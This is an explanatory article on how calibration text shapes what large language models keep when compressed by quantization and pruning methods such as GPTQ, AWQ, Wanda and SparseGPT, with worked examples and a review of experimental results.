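# Calibration Data in Model Compression and Editing: How Reference Text Decides What a Model Keeps

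## What is calibration data, and who chooses it?

Calibration data is a small sample of text, usually 128 passages, that engineers run through a trained language model when shrinking it without retraining. The compression method records how active each part of the network is as it processes the passages, then alters the network in the way that least changes its output on them. The method does not directly protect abilities that the passages don't exercise, so those abilities survive only to the extent that they depend on the same parts of the network that the passages use.

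People compress language models because they are large. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and takes up 326 gigabytes in the ordinary 16-bit format. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed Meta's OPT-175B, a public model of the same size, to about 63 gigabytes by storing nearly all its weights in three bits each. The compressed model ran on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while the original needed five. Compression took about four hours on a single processor, whereas training such a model takes tens to hundreds of processor-years. Because of this difference, most people who compress a large model do it after training, using a sample of text instead of a second training run.

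### Why compression needs text

The two common techniques are quantization, which stores weights (and sometimes activations) with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes weights altogether. A single unit with two inputs is enough to show both. It computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and x₁ and x₂ are activations, the numbers that the model computes inside its layers while it processes a text. Weights stay the same from one text to the next; activations do not. Let w₁ be 0.23 and w₂ be 0.7. Quantization moves each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. Four bits allow sixteen of them, so on a grid with steps of 0.1 the first weight becomes 0.2 and the second stays at 0.7. Pruning sets weights to zero, and a target of 50% means that one of these two has to go.

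The older rule, magnitude pruning, always deletes the smaller weight, here w₁. Suppose that on some text x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 1. The first input then contributes 11.5 to the output and the second only 0.7, so deleting w₁ does far more damage than deleting w₂. Even rounding w₁ slightly (0.03 × 50 = 1.5) does more harm than deleting w₂. On a text with the two activations swapped, all of these comparisons reverse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built their pruning method, Wanda, on a two-weight case of this kind. Similar gaps occur in real models: above roughly six billion weights, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the typical one. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which errors are tolerable, so somebody has to supply text.

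Researchers mostly measure the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that always gives it one in twenty has a perplexity of 20.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, used this measure to test how much activations matter. They rounded the weights of a 6.7-billion-weight OPT model to three bits, which raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 10.86 to 23.54. Then they kept 1% of the channels at full precision, where a channel is all the weights that share one input. Perplexity was 24.23 when they chose the channels at random and 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights, so neither method helped much. It fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations on a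 sample of text, which eliminated nearly all of the increase caused by rounding.

The results of heavy pruning also depend on the calibration sample. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights from Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Magnitude pruning, which uses no text, left the model with 9.5% of its original scores, averaged over general language, common sense, code and mathematics. Wanda, calibrated on ordinary web text, left it with 34.0%.

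Mild compression doesn't require a calibration sample. At eight bits per weight, plain rounding to the nearest value works well. At four bits, Frantar and colleagues found that plain rounding raised OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ, which uses a sample, raised it only to 8.37. At three bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, compared with 8.68 for GPTQ.

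### The usual text

The GPTQ paper also set the convention that much later work has followed. Its sample was 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens, about as much text as two novels. The passages came from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a filtered collection of English web pages. Frantar and colleagues described this as "generic text data" and stressed that a method gains no unfair help on benchmark tasks if it has seen no examples from them. That is a good reason to use C4 when comparing methods, but it has no bearing on whether web pages are the right text for a model that will be used to write code or answer questions in Portuguese.

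Two other corpora, WikiText and the Pile, are also used very often. WikiText contains Wikipedia articles that editors have marked as "Good" or "Featured". The Pile is a mixed collection that includes abstracts from the medical database PubMed and emails from the energy company Enron. Lin and colleagues calibrated AWQ on the Pile to avoid favouring any one domain.

Ideally the sample would resemble the model's training data, but laboratories rarely publish that data. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, listed nine prominent models of the time and found open training data for only two, Falcon and OLMo. Even published data can become unavailable, as the Pile did because of copyright violations. Web text therefore serves as a guess at the training data, and it is a poorer guess for some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2,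 which was trained in substantial part on text written by another model.

The figure of 128 passages also comes from the GPTQ paper, and a later test gave it some support. In *SparseGPT*, which introduced the pruning method of that name, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) varied the number of passages in powers of two. Perplexity improved quickly and then flattened, so they kept to 128 to save computing time and memory. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Going from 32 to 128 passages of C4 cut the perplexity of a half-pruned Qwen3-4B on C4 from 22.43 to 21.74, and going to 256 cut it only to 21.66.

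Skills other than prediction may not follow that curve, though. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, quantized Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and got a code score of 57.67% with 16 passages but 34.03% with 128. LLaMA3-8B under AWQ fell from 46.40% to 38.71% over the same range. They explain that extra passages can be poor examples for a specialised task. Results from two models don't settle how many passages to use, but the case for 128 was based on perplexity rather than code scores.

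Recent papers still follow the convention. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes 128 passages of C4 as the default for pruning. *QAM-W* (2026) calibrates four established quantization methods on 128 passages of WikiText-2, then measures perplexity on the test portion of the same corpus. Using the same corpus for both probably makes the results look better, since Lin and colleagues found that a compressed model scores best when the calibration and test text are of the same kind.

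### The early assumption that the choice hardly matters

For the first few years, hardly anyone treated the calibration sample as a decision. In their ethics statement, Frantar and colleagues called GPTQ task-agnostic because it "only uses a tiny amount of randomly-chosen data", so they foresaw no significant ethical implications from its technical details, though they did ask for a thorough study of how compression affects bias. The inference from random sampling is weak, because drawing at random stops a researcher from favouring particular passages but still yields only English web pages if the source contains nothing else.

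Frantar and Alistarh pruned the same model five times, using a different random sample of calibration data each time, and got a perplexity of 13.52 with a standard deviation of 0.075. They concluded that SparseGPT was "quite robust to the precise calibration data being used". But all five samples were web pages from C4, so the experiment shows only that the choice of sample within C4 has little effect on how well the pruned model predicts Wikipedia text. It doesn't test calibration data from other sources.

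Lin and colleagues did run that test on a small scale, calibrating and evaluating on two parts of the Pile, PubMed abstracts and Enron emails. With GPTQ at three bits, calibrating on one part and evaluating on the other raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points compared with using the same part for both. With AWQ, the increase was 0.5 to 0.6 points. This makes sense because AWQ measures only the average size of each activation, while GPTQ also adjusts the remaining weights to fit the sample, which gives it more room to overfit. Lin and colleagues rightly presented the result as a point in AWQ's favour, but it was also early evidence against the general assumption.

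The first systematic study was Williams and Aletras's *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023). They applied four compression methods to nine models, using ten samples from each of five corpora, which produced 1,800 compressed models. Task scores varied even between samples from C4 alone. LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT scored from 66.4% to 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, depending on which random passages were used for calibration. Four-bit quantization varied much less on average, so the old assumption was partly right.

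Researchers still generally assume by default that compression methods are robust to the choice of calibration data, according to He et al. (2025). *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti et al., 2026) observes that researchers have put less emphasis on selecting this data than on devising new methods.

### Who makes the choice

Very often, the people who develop a compression method also choose its calibration data. Frantar and Alistarh took the sampling procedure for SparseGPT from the GPTQ paper. Sun and colleagues then used exactly the same data as SparseGPT to make their comparison fair. These choices were sensible for research papers, but the procedure then passed into software that people use for other purposes. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of openly available models, sets the dataset to C4 in the GPTQ example in its current documentation. Users can supply their own text,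 but Hugging Face calls it "highly recommended" to use the dataset from the GPTQ paper.

Other toolmakers leave more of the choice to users. vLLM's *Choosing your dataset*, a guide from an open-source project for running language models, advises users to match the sample to the intended use, such as chat transcripts for an assistant or code for a coding model. It also advises starting with a standard set and 128 to 256 samples, though vLLM's code defaults to 512. AMD's *Quark ONNX Quantization Tutorial For GPTQ* comes with a loader for three ready-made corpora (an extract of the Pile, CNN and Daily Mail news stories, and WikiText), and a user in a hurry will pick one of those.

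Laboratories also choose calibration data when they release compressed copies of their own models. Qwen's documentation page *GPTQ* lists official four-bit and eight-bit versions for each size of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen advises people who have fine-tuned one of its models on their own examples to calibrate on that training data, which differs from Hugging Face's advice.

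Third parties who download a model, compress it and upload the result also choose calibration data, sometimes for slight reasons. On a Hugging Face discussion page, *Calibration dataset choice*, iproskurina asked one such publisher why the compressed models always used WikiText when the GPTQ paper had used C4. The publisher replied that they believed WikiText gives "slightly better perplexity but it's not too much". Other contributors put in far more effort. The *Calibration Dataset* on Hugging Face holds 32,107 examples, including transcripts of coding agents and science questions in Spanish. Volunteers also compile importance matrices, files that record which weights were most active on a text they chose. The person who runs the model usually has no part in these choices.

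### Beyond compression

Quantization and pruning are among the post-hoc methods, which change or analyse a model after training. Some others also learn from text or example pairs, and the general term for this material is reference data. Factual editing changes the weights to rewrite a particular fact. Activation steering adds a direction to the activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret those directions.

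| Use | What the method takes from the data | What this determines |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The size and range of the activations | Which weights keep the most accurate values, and where the grid of permitted values lies |
| Pruning | How strongly each input is active | Which weights or larger parts disappear |
| Factual editing | The new fact, plus typical activations on general text | Which existing associations the edit disturbs least |
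| Activation steering | The difference in activations between contrasting examples, such as polite and rude replies | The direction that the operator adds |
| Sparse autoencoder training | Activations over a very large body of text | Which recurring patterns get a direction of their own |

In each of these uses, choosing the reference data involves a hidden value choice. No post-hoc method preserves or represents everything, and the data determines how much each kind of error counts. Errors on text like the sample count in full, while errors on other text may count for almost nothing. Choosing the data therefore amounts to judging which uses of a model matter. Whether or not a neutral choice exists, the people who make this judgement seldom state or defend it.

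## How does a small sample of text decide which weights are kept?

Most compression methods work through a model one layer at a time. For each layer, they try to keep the squared difference between the outputs of the original and compressed weights small on the calibration sample. Williams and Aletras describe pruning and quantization as the same problem with different constraints, and the calibration text affects both through a single matrix.

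### The layer-wise error

Take the unit with two inputs again, and suppose that compression changes its weights by d₁ and d₂. On one token the output changes by d₁x₁ + d₂x₂. Squaring this and adding it up over all the tokens in the sample gives

error = d₁²C₁₁ + 2d₁d₂C₁₂ + d₂²C₂₂

Here C₁₁ is the sum of x₁² over the sample, C₂₂ is the sum of x₂², and C₁₂ is the sum of the products x₁x₂, which is large when the two inputs tend to rise and fall together. Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, but the calculation is the same. If W holds the original weights, Ŵ the compressed ones, ΔW the difference between them, and X the inputs with one column per token, then

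‖WX − ŴX‖² = tr(ΔW·C·ΔWᵀ), with C = XXᵀ

where tr, the trace, adds up the errors of the separate outputs. C is the input covariance, and nothing else about the sample enters the error. If a page of recipes and a page of case law happened to produce the same C in some layer, they would be interchangeable there.

If x₂ is zero on every token of the sample, then C₂₂ and C₁₂ are zero, and w₂ can take any value without affecting the output on the sample. The same can happen to a combination of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are equal on every token, then raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 leaves the output on the sample unchanged. On other text, where the two inputs differ, that change can cause large errors. Mathematicians call such a combination a direction, and a weight error in a direction that the sample never activates has no effect on the sample's output.

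Samples of 262,144 tokens probably leave few directions unused, but they give those directions very unequal weight. In *QuIP*, Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) measured the strength of each direction in C (its eigenvalue) for OPT models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. In the vast majority of layers, fewer than a quarter of the directions had more than 1% of the strength of the strongest one. In those layers, an error in most directions counts for at most a hundredth of what the same error would count for in the strongest direction. This measurement doesn't show whether the weak directions are useless in general or only on the text used in the test.

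### Rounding without a sample

Round-to-nearest is the usual baseline for quantization methods because it needs no text. It divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and finds the largest weight in each. With N bits, the step between allowed values is that weight divided by 2^(N−1), so a group whose largest weight is 0.8 gets a step of 0.1 at four bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value moves it by at most half a step.

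### Wanda

Wanda gives each weight a score, its size multiplied by the norm of its input:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared activations over the sample, so ‖x₁‖² is C₁₁. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the error formula gives w²C₁₁, which is the square of the score. Wanda therefore ranks weights by the error that removing each one alone would cause, leaving out C₁₂ and the other entries that link two inputs.

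The sample runs through the first layer, and the software records the norm of each input. For each output, it sorts the weights by score and sets the lowest half, or whatever share the user wants, to zero. The remaining weights keep their original values. The sample then passes through the pruned layer to produce the inputs for the next one.

The choice of which weights to compare with each other matters a good deal. Sun and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B with half its weights removed. Comparing weights within each output gave a perplexity of 7.26, and comparing them across the whole layer gave 7.95. They also tried comparing only weights that share an input. These weights have the same norm, so the text has no influence on their ranking. Perplexity was 8.86, against 17.29 for ordinary magnitude pruning across the layer. Pruning without text can thus do much better than ordinary magnitude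 pruning, although Wanda's use of text still improved on it.

### An example with two languages

Suppose a unit has two weights, 1.0 and 0.8, and one must be removed. The corresponding input norms are 10 and 1 on a sample of English, and 2 and 9 on a Swahili sample of the same length.

| Sample | Score of first weight (1.0) | Score of second weight (0.8) | Wanda removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0.8 | The second |
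| Swahili | 2 | 7.2 | The first |
| Half of each | 7.2 | 5.1 | The second |

Wanda still removes the weight needed for Swahili when the sample is an even mix of the two languages. It pools the squared norms over all tokens, so if Swahili makes up a share p of the sample, the squared score of the first weight is 100 − 96p and that of the second is 0.64 × (1 + 80p). The second score is higher, and Wanda keeps the second weight, only if Swahili makes up more than about 67.5% of the sample.

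With the even mix, removing the second weight minimises the total error, but about 99% of that error comes from the Swahili sample, which makes up only half of the text. The error is 0.64 on the English sample and 51.84 on the Swahili one.

Pruning either keeps a weight or removes it, so including some text for a language or skill may not protect any of the weights it depends on. In this example, a sample with 60% Swahili gives exactly the same pruned unit as one with none. A real layer has thousands of weights per output, each with its own threshold, so adding a little Swahili would probably save the weights that were close to the cut. But the number saved may not be proportional to the amount added.

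The influence of a text depends on the size of the activations it produces as well as its share of the tokens. The norms add up squared activations, so text that produces activations twice as large has four times the influence per token. A sample with equal numbers of tokens from ten languages can therefore still favour some of them.

### Compensating for errors

SparseGPT and GPTQ also change the weights that remain, to make up for the damage. This is where the links between inputs come in.

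Suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 100 and C₁₂ is 80, so the two inputs usually rise and fall together. Removing a first weight of 1.0 without changing the second causes an error of 100. But because the inputs are correlated, increasing the second weight can partly compensate. The best increase is C₁₂/C₂₂, or 0.8, which cuts the error to 36.

Suppose the altered unit then runs on different text, where the inputs are just as active but uncorrelated, so C₁₂ is 0. Removing the first weight still contributes 100 to the error, and enlarging the second adds 64. The total is 164, compared with 100 if the second weight had been left unchanged. Compensation helps only to the extent that inputs correlated in the sample are also correlated in other text.

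Frantar and colleagues apply this idea to rounding. GPTQ handles a layer as follows:

1. It runs the sample through the layer, computes H = 2XXᵀ + λI, and inverts it. The term λI adds a small constant to each diagonal entry.
2. It rounds the first column, meaning all the weights that share the first input, to the nearest values on the grid.
3. It divides each rounding error by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse, multiplies the result by the rest of that row of the inverse, and subtracts the product from the weights that it has not yet rounded.
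4. It moves to the next column and repeats the process until none are left.

At each step, an earlier method based on the same principle rounded the weight whose rounding would do the least harm, which required separate calculations for every output. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked nearly as well on large layers. A fixed order lets all outputs share the same inverse, which makes the method much faster.

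GPTQ sets the constant λ to 1% of the average diagonal value to keep the arithmetic stable. As a side effect, λ gives every direction a small minimum strength, so errors in directions absent from the sample get a very small penalty instead of none.

SparseGPT makes the same sweep through the columns but removes weights instead of rounding them. It takes 128 columns at a time and scores each weight by the error that would remain after the best correction, which is w² divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse (36 instead of 100 in the example). It then sets the weights with the lowest scores to zero and corrects the columns that follow. Sun and colleagues showed that this score reduces to Wanda's if λ is zero and the entries of C that link two inputs are ignored.

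Chee and colleagues calculated how much GPTQ, a compensating method, gains from the sample in a simplified setting where weights are random and the grid consists of the whole numbers. The average error of round-to-nearest is proportional to the sum of C's diagonal entries, while GPTQ's is proportional to a smaller sum, at most 65% as large in the OPT models they measured. The two sums would be equal if the inputs were uncorrelated, so in this setting GPTQ's whole advantage over plain rounding comes from correlations in the calibration text.

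Correlations are also harder to estimate than norms. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda estimates 4,096 norms, while SparseGPT estimates the roughly 8.4 million distinct entries of C. Sun and colleagues found Wanda much more robust than SparseGPT when calibration text was scarce. With a single passage, Wanda reached a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 7.26 with the usual 128 passages.

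For both reasons, the methods that compensate through C should depend most on the choice of text, and experiments mostly support this. Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT and with Wanda, removing two of every four adjacent weights and drawing the sample from each of five corpora in turn. Average task scores ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with SparseGPT but only from 52.2% to 52.7% with Wanda. SparseGPT had both the best and the worst result, so compensation helped when the text suited the tasks.

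The same experiment shows that compensation alone doesn't make a method sensitive to the calibration text. Four-bit GPTQ scored between 63.1% and 63.3% whichever corpus was used, close to the original model's 64.3%. GPTQ's corrections are proportional to the rounding errors, which are small at four bits, so even a poorly chosen correction does little harm.

In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B to four bits and varied the language of the sample. Averaged over ten languages, the best alternative to English text improved perplexity by 3.52 points with GPTQ and by about 0.35 with AWQ. They linked GPTQ's larger changes to differences in the inverse of H from one language to another. GPTQ calibrated on English had an average perplexity of 21.62, worse than the 19.65 of plain rounding with no sample, although it did marginally better on English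 itself (8.30 against 8.33). This is the pattern the two-input example would predict. The exact gaps call for some caution because the AWQ models in the same comparison had a better average perplexity than the uncompressed original, which is hard to explain.

### Scaling instead of compensating

AWQ instead protects weights by scaling them up before rounding. It multiplies a weight by some factor s and divides the weight's input by s, which would leave their product unchanged if there were no rounding. If the rounding step is 0.1, a weight can be off by up to 0.05. If the software doubles the weight before rounding, the error is still at most 0.05, but halving the input halves the error's effect, as if the original weight were off by at most 0.025.

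This works only while the enlarged weight stays below the largest weight in its group. Beyond that point the step grows, and the other weights in the group are rounded more coarsely. Lin and colleagues tested this on the same three-bit OPT model as before, enlarging the weights in the 1% of channels with the largest activations instead of keeping them at full precision. Doubling these weights cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, almost as low as keeping them at full precision had. Quadrupling them was slightly worse, at 12.36, because the step had changed in about a fifth of the groups.

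AWQ therefore has to balance the important channels against the rest. It measures each channel's average activation size on the sample and raises it to a power α to get that channel's scale. The scaling ranges from none at α = 0 to its strongest at α = 1. For each layer, AWQ tries 20 values of α and keeps the one that gives the smallest error for that layer on the sample.

The error on the sample thus affects only one number per layer, while the rest depends on average activation sizes. Chimoto and colleagues give another reason for AWQ's stability. In the two weight matrices they plotted, the same channels had the largest activations whatever the calibration language, and only the sizes of those activations changed. That wouldn't protect AWQ against text that activates different channels.

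SmoothQuant uses the same multiplication trick to make activations easier to round. GPTQ and AWQ normally store only the weights in fewer bits, whereas SmoothQuant stores both weights and activations in eight, which speeds up the arithmetic. Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them are much larger than the rest. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculated in *SmoothQuant* that if one grid covers every channel, the values in an ordinary channel span only two or three of the 256 levels.

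SmoothQuant divides each activation channel by a factor s and multiplies the matching weights by s:

s = (largest activation)^α / (largest weight)^(1−α)

With α at 0.5, a channel whose largest activation is 64 and whose largest weight is 0.25 gets a factor of 16, which brings both maxima to 4. An ordinary channel whose largest activation is 1, with the same largest weight, gets a factor of 2, which brings both maxima to 0.5. The ratio of the two channels' largest activations falls from 64 to 8. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for the OPT and BLOOM models and 0.75 for GLM-130B, whose activations had more outliers. They measured the activation maxima on 512 random sentences from the Pile.

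So few sentences could be enough because the very large activations stayed in the same channels from token to token. Still, a maximum depends only on the most extreme token in the sample, unlike an average or a norm, which uses every token.

| Method | What it takes from the sample | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Nothing | Moves every weight to the nearest grid value |
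| Wanda | The norm of each input | Removes the weights with the lowest product of size and norm |
| AWQ | The average size of each activation, and the layer-wise error | Enlarges weights on active channels before rounding |
| SmoothQuant | The largest activation in each channel | Shifts the large range of some activations onto the weights |
| SparseGPT | The whole of C | Removes weights and corrects the remaining ones |
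| GPTQ | The whole of C | Rounds weights and corrects the remaining ones |

### Clipping

Storing activations in fewer bits creates a risk that doesn't arise when only the weights are rounded. The grid must cover the range of the activations, and Xiao and colleagues distinguish two ways of setting that range. Dynamic quantization measures the largest activation while the model runs. Static quantization fixes the range in advance from the calibration sample, which makes the model faster.

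Suppose the largest activation in the sample is 7.5. An eight-bit grid has 127 steps on each side of zero, so each step is about 0.06 and ordinary rounding errors are at most 0.03. If an activation of 9 turns up later, the software clips it, storing it as 7.5, the largest value on the grid. The error of 1.5 is about fifty times larger than the worst rounding error. Adding text with larger activations to the sample prevents this clipping, but it also makes the steps wider, so everything else is stored less precisely.

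A dynamic range avoids clipping, but the result still depends partly on the sample because SmoothQuant computes its factors from the calibration text. If a channel has large activations only on text outside the sample, its factor will be too small. The range then stretches to cover that channel, leaving few quantization levels for the ordinary channels.

Researchers sometimes attribute results to clipping when it couldn't have occurred. Chimoto and colleagues found that Swahili calibration worsened GPTQ's average perplexity and French calibration worsened AWQ's. Both methods left activations in 16 bits, so no range from the sample could clip them. They suggested clipping because last-layer activations reached about 7.5 on the Swahili sample but exceeded 8 on most of the test languages. For GPTQ, the changes in C that they also measured are a more likely cause.

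### What a small layer error leaves open

All of this concerns the output of single layers on the sample, while users care about what the whole model writes. A small error in a layer's output doesn't guarantee that the whole model will write well, even on text like the sample.

Part of the reason is that the layer-wise error gives equal weight to the squared error of every output, even though later layers may depend heavily on one output and hardly at all on another. Frantar and Alistarh call SparseGPT "entirely local", because it uses no information about how a layer's output affects the model's final predictions. The formula also sums the error over all tokens, so the few digits that may determine the answer to an arithmetic problem contribute only a tiny part of the total.

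Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer. Fitting several weight matrices together lets them offset each other's errors. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that fitting matrices in blocks works better than fitting them singly, with no further improvement from units larger than half a block. When MiniPile, another general corpus, replaced C4 as calibration text for LLaMA-3-8B, performance improved slightly but the gap between the two methods stayed nearly the same, so changing the text didn't make up for fitting matrices singly.

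Reducing the error on the calibration sample further can even make the model worse on other text. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a series of increasingly thorough corrections to LLaMA-7B after SparseGPT had removed half its weights, using 256 passages from C4. The first steps cut the error at the end of the network from 2.86 to 0.48 and improved average perplexity from 9.67 to 8.86. The last step, which fitted neighbouring blocks together, cut the error on the sample to 0.37. But the model had begun to fit peculiarities of the sample, so the error on Wikipedia text rose from 2.30 to 2.53 and average perplexity worsened to 8.99.

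For SparseGPT, average accuracy on seven tasks was 55.5% before any of these corrections and 55.1% after all of them, although the error on the sample had fallen by almost 90%. For Wanda, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, then fell to 55.9% after the last step. SparseGPT had already adjusted its weights to the sample once, which may explain why further fitting didn't improve its accuracy.

A lower error can also help some skills and not others. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B to four bits and tested it on financial tasks. GPTQ, calibrated on WikiText, did better on average than round-to-nearest, but mainly because of gains on classification tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment. On questions that required calculation, GPTQ lost about as much as round-to-nearest. Ye and colleagues suspect that fitting the weights to general text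 preserves language understanding better than multi-step arithmetic, but they point out that comparing two methods can't establish this.

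## How much do a compressed model's skills depend on the text chosen?

After heavy pruning, changing the calibration text can move a model's score on a particular skill by ten points or more. After four-bit quantization, it usually moves scores by a point or less, at least when the texts compared are all general English. Researchers disagree about what specialised text does to a quantized model, and some of the largest reported effects are hard to explain.

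### Different samples and different corpora

Williams and Aletras ran 19,800 evaluations on their 1,800 compressed models, 11 for each. Scores varied most on RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT scored from 52.7% to 61.7%, depending on which of ten random samples of C4 they used. RTE has far fewer test items than the other tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky answers probably account for part of that nine-point range. The 6.6-point range on BoolQ, which has more items, is harder to attribute to chance.

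Averages over many tasks vary much less. For the same model and method, the standard deviation of mean accuracy across samples of C4 was only 0.4 points. Gaps between corpora could be larger. Vicuna-7B, a chat model, averaged 52.7% when SparseGPT was calibrated on news stories and 56.3% with RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Under SparseGPT, RefinedWeb was the best source for eight of the nine models, and Wikipedia was the worst for eight.

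The choice of corpus mattered less in four-bit quantization. With GPTQ, it changed a model's average score by about half a point at most. With SpQR, which keeps outlier weights at higher precision, corpora typically differed by around 0.2 points. SpQR loses almost no performance, so a better sample can't improve the result much.

The experiment also showed why the early perplexity-based robustness checks were misleading. Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna-7B ten times, each time with a different sample of news text. Perplexity barely changed (12.72, with a standard deviation of 0.18), but accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. For LLaMA-7B under SparseGPT, calibrating on Wikipedia gave the best perplexity of the five sources (9.96, against 11.06 for C4) but the worst task accuracy (52.0%, against 53.9% for C4). The perplexity test used Wikipedia articles, so calibrating on similar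 text improved the score.

These tests used only English and models released in 2022 and 2023, and most tasks required the model to pick an answer rather than write one. Later studies have used newer models, harder tasks, and calibration text that differs from web pages much more than news stories do.

### Text on a single subject

He and colleagues calibrated on question sets about one subject each: CommonsenseQA for everyday reasoning, MathQA for mathematics and CodeQA for programming. They compressed LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two pruning methods and two four-bit quantization methods, then tested all three skills. These are some of their scores for LLaMA3-8B, in per cent:

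| Method | Calibration text | Commonsense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 65.63 | 38.98 | 43.03 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | WikiText | 41.85 | 19.18 | 15.34 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | CommonsenseQA | 45.23 | 17.45 | 13.76 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | MathQA | 39.62 | 23.56 | 14.21 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | CodeQA | 38.95 | 16.82 | 19.28 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | WikiText | 65.26 | 36.46 | 38.71 |
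| AWQ, 4-bit | CommonsenseQA | 69.37 | 34.21 | 36.22 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | MathQA | 64.15 | 41.85 | 35.89 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | CodeQA | 63.92 | 33.42 | 44.62 |

For both models and all four methods, calibrating on text about a subject gave the best score in that subject but lowered scores in the other two below their WikiText level. Perplexity also got worse every time. One would expect such losses from the layer-wise error.

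The size of the effect is harder to believe. Calibrating with MathQA instead of WikiText raised maths scores by an average of 4.4 points in the pruned models and 6.2 points in the quantized ones, although the quantized models had lost far less. Some quantized models also scored higher than the originals. He and colleagues report a code score of 50.91% for the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B, but 62.10% for the AWQ version calibrated with WikiText and 68.73% for the one calibrated with CodeQA. There is no obvious reason why rounding weights to four bits would add even 11 points, so the original and compressed models may have been tested under slightly different conditions.

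Some of the reported scores are also inconsistent. In the comparison of subjects, GPTQ calibrated on CommonsenseQA gives LLaMA3-8B a commonsense score of 68.75%, 3.5 points above WikiText. A later table lists what appears to be the same configuration at 64.87%, slightly below WikiText. He and colleagues also write that switching from Wikipedia to C4 raised LLaMA3-8B's code score from 34.83% to 44.29%, but in their main comparison GPTQ goes from the same 34.83% to only 35.80%. Each score is an average over five random seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain the discrepancies. The direction of the subject effect is consistent enough to take seriously, but its size in quantized models needs independent replication.

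### Format, length and number of passages

The way a calibration example is written may matter as much as its subject. He and colleagues prepared CommonsenseQA in three forms: questions alone, questions with answers, and questions with answers and written-out reasoning. The version with reasoning worked best, raising the maths score of Qwen2.5-7B under AWQ to 51.84%, from 47.34% with general text, even though the questions weren't about maths. In the comparison of subjects, CommonsenseQA had lowered the same score to 45.21%. The most likely reason for the gain is that step-by-step explanations produce some of the same activations whatever they are about.

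Harder questions also helped reasoning. With SparseGPT on LLaMA3-8B, calibrating on difficult problems instead of WikiText improved maths by 8.4% but made perplexity 12.1% worse. A mixture of easy and hard problems kept most of the maths gain (7.2%) and made perplexity only 4.2% worse.

No single passage length was best. Cutting passages from 2,048 tokens to much shorter ones lowered SparseGPT's maths score by as much as 25.5%. Under AWQ, LLaMA3-8B's code score rose and fell between 38.71% and 47.53% as the length changed, and was lowest at the standard 2,048 tokens.

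The number of passages matters most for methods that estimate correlations. Williams and Aletras compressed LLaMA-7B using one passage and then using 128. SparseGPT's perplexity fell from 55.26 to 11.12, while Wanda's fell only from 12.50 to 11.56 and GPTQ's from 6.13 to 5.90. Increasing the number of passages to 512 raised SparseGPT's average accuracy by 0.4 points, but the other methods had already levelled off.

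A larger calibration sample can improve a model's perplexity without making its answers much more accurate. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) removed seven of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B and replaced them with a single matrix fitted to passages of C4. Increasing the sample from 16 passages to 128 cut average perplexity from 30.19 to 25.89, but accuracy on nine reasoning tasks rose only from 59.31% to 60.04%.

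Qwen2.5-7B's code score under GPTQ fell unexpectedly from 57.67% to 34.03% when He and colleagues increased the number of calibration passages from 16 to 128. They suggest that the extra passages were poor, but three different corpora would then all have to contain about equally harmful passages, since 128 passages from C4 gave 34.92% and 128 from SlimPajama (a cleaned mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers) gave 34.68%. The uncompressed model scored 50.91%, so it also remains to be explained why GPTQ with 16 passages raised the score by nearly seven points.

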